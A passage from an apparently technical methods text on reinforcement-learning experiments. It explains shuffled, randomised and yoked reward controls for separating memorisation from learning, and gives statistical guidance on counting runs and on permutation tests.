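The timing of success within an episode is another clue, since an agent that has memorised a level is right from the first move. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) gave agents several attempts at finding a door in the same layout. Agents with a working memory behaved like agents that learn as they go, with their success rate rising from about 15% on the first attempt to above 80% on the ninth. A version without memory stayed near its first-attempt rate.

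Some agents combine the two. *Been There, Done That* (2018) gave agents sets of slot machines that reappeared in later episodes, each set with a barcode that identified its payouts. The agents could save what they had learned about a barcode in an external memory and retrieve it when the barcode returned. The experimenters regularly emptied this memory and reassigned the barcodes, so that the network could not build any one assignment into its weights. Between resets, the agent memorises levels in the external memory, while its weights learn how to use that memory. An experimenter should therefore say whether "stored" refers to the weights or to a memory that can be emptied.

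### Shuffling and drawing new rewards

Replacing the true reward with random numbers can change its average and distribution as well as remove its meaning. Suppose a dataset has 100 transitions, 5 with a reward of 1 and 95 with a reward of 0. Uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 would raise the average reward from 0.05 to about 0.5 and give every transition a positive reward. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause could be the higher average or the more even spread of rewards.

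*Shuffling* avoids this by reassigning the existing rewards to different transitions. There are still five 1s and ninety-five 0s, but they are no longer systematically related to what the agent did. In language-model training, shuffling the rewards within a group of answers has the same benefit over a coin flip. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, a shuffle rewards 4 answers at random and leaves the sizes of the advantages unchanged, whereas a fair coin rewards about 8 and changes those sizes.

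The information a shuffle destroys depends on which rewards it exchanges. Shuffling rewards only within each episode preserves the episode's total, so an algorithm that compares whole episodes by their undiscounted return can still learn which ones went well. Shuffling individual rewards across episodes removes that information but also mixes early rewards with late ones. A third option is to exchange whole reward sequences between episodes, which keeps the rewards in order.

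*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) used the third option on models that predict people's choices from their earlier choices and rewards. The researchers replaced each participant's rewards with another participant's complete reward sequence. They compared this edit with setting every reward to 50, substituting a placeholder and deleting the rewards. The size of the effect depended on both the edit and the model. Even a simulated participant with known parameters responded by different amounts to two valid edits, and replacing only the latest reward had a different effect from replacing the whole history. Reports therefore need to name the edit when they give an effect of removing the reward. As the paper points out, none of these edits measures what would happen if an acting agent received different rewards and changed its behaviour in response.

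Shuffling is useless if all the rewards are equal, as in standard Cartpole, where every step earns +1. If 90% of rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, shuffling removes the signal even though the new reward matches the original in 82% of cases. A transition has a 90% chance of a 1 after the shuffle whether it had a 1 or a 0 before, so *J* is 0 on average. The experimenter should therefore check the correlation between old and new rewards rather than the share that match.

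### The yoked control

The rewards of an agent that chooses its own actions can't be shuffled in advance, because they depend on what it does. Psychologists solved this problem for animals by testing them in pairs. In a 1967 experiment, one dog in each pair could end an electric shock by pressing a panel. The other dog was *yoked* to it and received shocks of the same number and duration whatever it did. The two dogs therefore differed in their control over the shocks but not in the amount they received. Later, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape shocks in a new box.

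*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied the design to copies of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. In the animal version, the two dogs are different individuals, and the shocks end at times that suit the dog in control, a weakness the psychologist Russell Church pointed out in 1964. Using copies of a model removes this weakness because they start out identical.

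The first experiment worked as follows:

1. The model played a game in which it answered A or B twice. It had already learned to answer B, then A.
2. One copy received a reward with probability 0.9 for that sequence and 0.1 for any other. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered.
3. Both copies also paid 0.2 whenever they began with B, so that their answers had some consequence even without control over the reward.
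4. After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer symbols and four possible target sequences.

The copies with control learned the new task faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the early and late stages of training, their gain in reward was 4.02 points larger than that of the yoked copies (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). Both groups reached about the same final level. In a repeat with eight newly trained starting models, the yoked copies learned about as fast as reference copies that had received no rewards, so the difference in learning speed came more from the benefit of having control than from any harm caused by lacking it.

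But the rewards also changed what the twins practised. Across the eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies gave it in 634. Schulz also trained further copies on the answers from the copies with control, without the rewards. These gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control, so most of the benefit could have come from practice. Yoking gives both learners the same rewards, but their experience can still differ when each chooses its own actions.

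The second experiment fixed the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same sequences in the same order, with two rewards in every batch of eight plays. For one copy the rewards always followed B, then A, while for the other they went to two plays chosen without regard to the answers. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average (7.71 to 9.45). The difference in later learning must come from which plays were rewarded, though Schulz leaves open whether the link between answer and reward matters in itself or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect.

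These results come from small models and simple games, and they measure how fast a model learns its next task rather than memorisation. The yoked design would still improve on the coin flips in the mathematics experiments. In Schulz's game, the copies with control gave the right sequence almost every time, so they must have been rewarded in about 89% of plays, and their twins received just as much. A coin flip gives rewards at the same rate throughout training, whereas a model yoked to a successful true-reward run would receive few at first and many later. Any difference between the yoked model and the true-reward run could therefore not come from the amount or timing of reward. Adding a pair with fixed answers would show how much of the remaining difference comes from practice.

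### Counting runs and choosing among them

Most of these comparisons rest on a few training runs. Each run has its own starting weights, sequence of experience and often random rewards. Every test score from a run depends on all of these, so the sample size is the number of runs rather than the number of scores.

Suppose the models from eight training runs average 50% accuracy on 200 test problems each. Treating the 1,600 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.25 percentage points. But if the runs' final accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, which can easily happen with random rewards, the standard error of their mean is 25/√8, or about 8.8 points. The 1.25-point error describes only how precisely the test measured these eight models.

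Schulz counts each pair of twins as one observation, because the twins share a starting model and a stream of reward draws. When he compares several starting models, he counts each starting model as one observation. He calculates how often an average difference as large as the observed one would arise if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With eight pairs, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, however large the effect, and it reaches that minimum when all eight differences are positive. With 16 pairs, the minimum is 2/2¹⁶, or about 0.00003.

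A *permutation test* applies the same idea to shuffled rewards. The experimenter trains one agent on the true rewards and *m* agents on separately shuffled ones. If *b* of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the true-reward run, the p-value is

$$
p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}.
$$

If the arrangement of the rewards made no difference, the true-reward run would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with 19 shuffled runs. If none of the shuffled runs is as good, *p* is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 shuffled runs. If two of them match or beat the true-reward run, *p* is 3/20, or 0.15. The lowest possible *p* is 0.1 with nine shuffled runs and 0.01 with 99.

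This holds only if the runs are otherwise alike. Each shuffled run needs its own shuffle and its own training seed. Settings tuned on the true reward give the true-reward run an unfair advantage. Several runs of each kind are also safer than a single true-reward run. If a quarter of true-reward runs fail for unrelated reasons, a test with only one will miss even a very large effect at least a quarter of the time. Mao and colleagues used four true-reward runs and eight random ones at each checkpoint. Twelve runs can be divided into groups of four and eight in 495 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.002.

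Picking the best run can create an apparent effect by chance. If 20 runs differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will on average be about 9 points above the mean. Comparing the best runs from groups of unequal size makes this worse. If each run has a 10% chance of a large gain, at least one of eight runs will show it 57% of the time, compared with 34% for four runs. A chart comparing the best random-reward run with the best true-reward run should therefore use the same number of runs for each reward, and should also show the means and individual scores.

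Wang and colleagues handled selection better than most. They tried 100 combinations of settings, picked the best five on half of the 300 test episodes and reported their results on the other half. Luck on the first 150 episodes would not carry over to the second 150. As with the selected maze runs, the reported result still describes only the best 5% of the combinations tried.

### The designs side by side

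A result that fits memorisation usually fits another explanation too, and each design needs its own control. The table applies only if there are enough runs to rule out chance.

| Design | Result expected if the agent memorises | Other explanations of that result | Control that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random rewards | Training return above the ceiling for an agent that cannot recognise levels | It learns the rewards within the episode; a simple rule covers a few large regions | New levels with new random rewards; many small regions |
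| Fresh flips, *p* below one half | None, as there is nothing stable to store; a good true score is expected anyway | The average reward still favours the true task | Fixed flips at the same *p*, comparing choices in flipped and unflipped levels |
| Fresh coin flips, pretrained model | Better scores on problems from its earlier training data | Useful habits, a better answer format, drift | New problems of the same kind and difficulty; scoring that ignores format |
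| Zero or constant rewards | Good scores from repeating familiar behaviour | Early endings favour long or short episodes; pessimism in offline learning | Episodes of equal length; both +1 and −1; tests on new levels |
| Negated rewards | Old behaviour persists during further training | Too little new experience; pessimism in offline learning | Training from scratch on the negated reward, with the agent acting for itself |
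| Reward moved after training | The agent goes to the old place | It follows another cue, as with the moved coin; it cannot observe the change | New levels with the reward in the usual place and elsewhere, visible to the agent |
| Shuffled rewards | High return on the shuffled training rewards, none of it carried over to new shuffles | The shuffle kept each episode's total; the rewards were nearly all equal | Shuffling across episodes; checking the correlation with the true rewards |
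| Yoked rewards, pretrained model | The yoked copy improves as much as its partner on familiar problems | Practice alone brings out a general skill | The same fixed answers for both copies; a copy without rewards; new problems |
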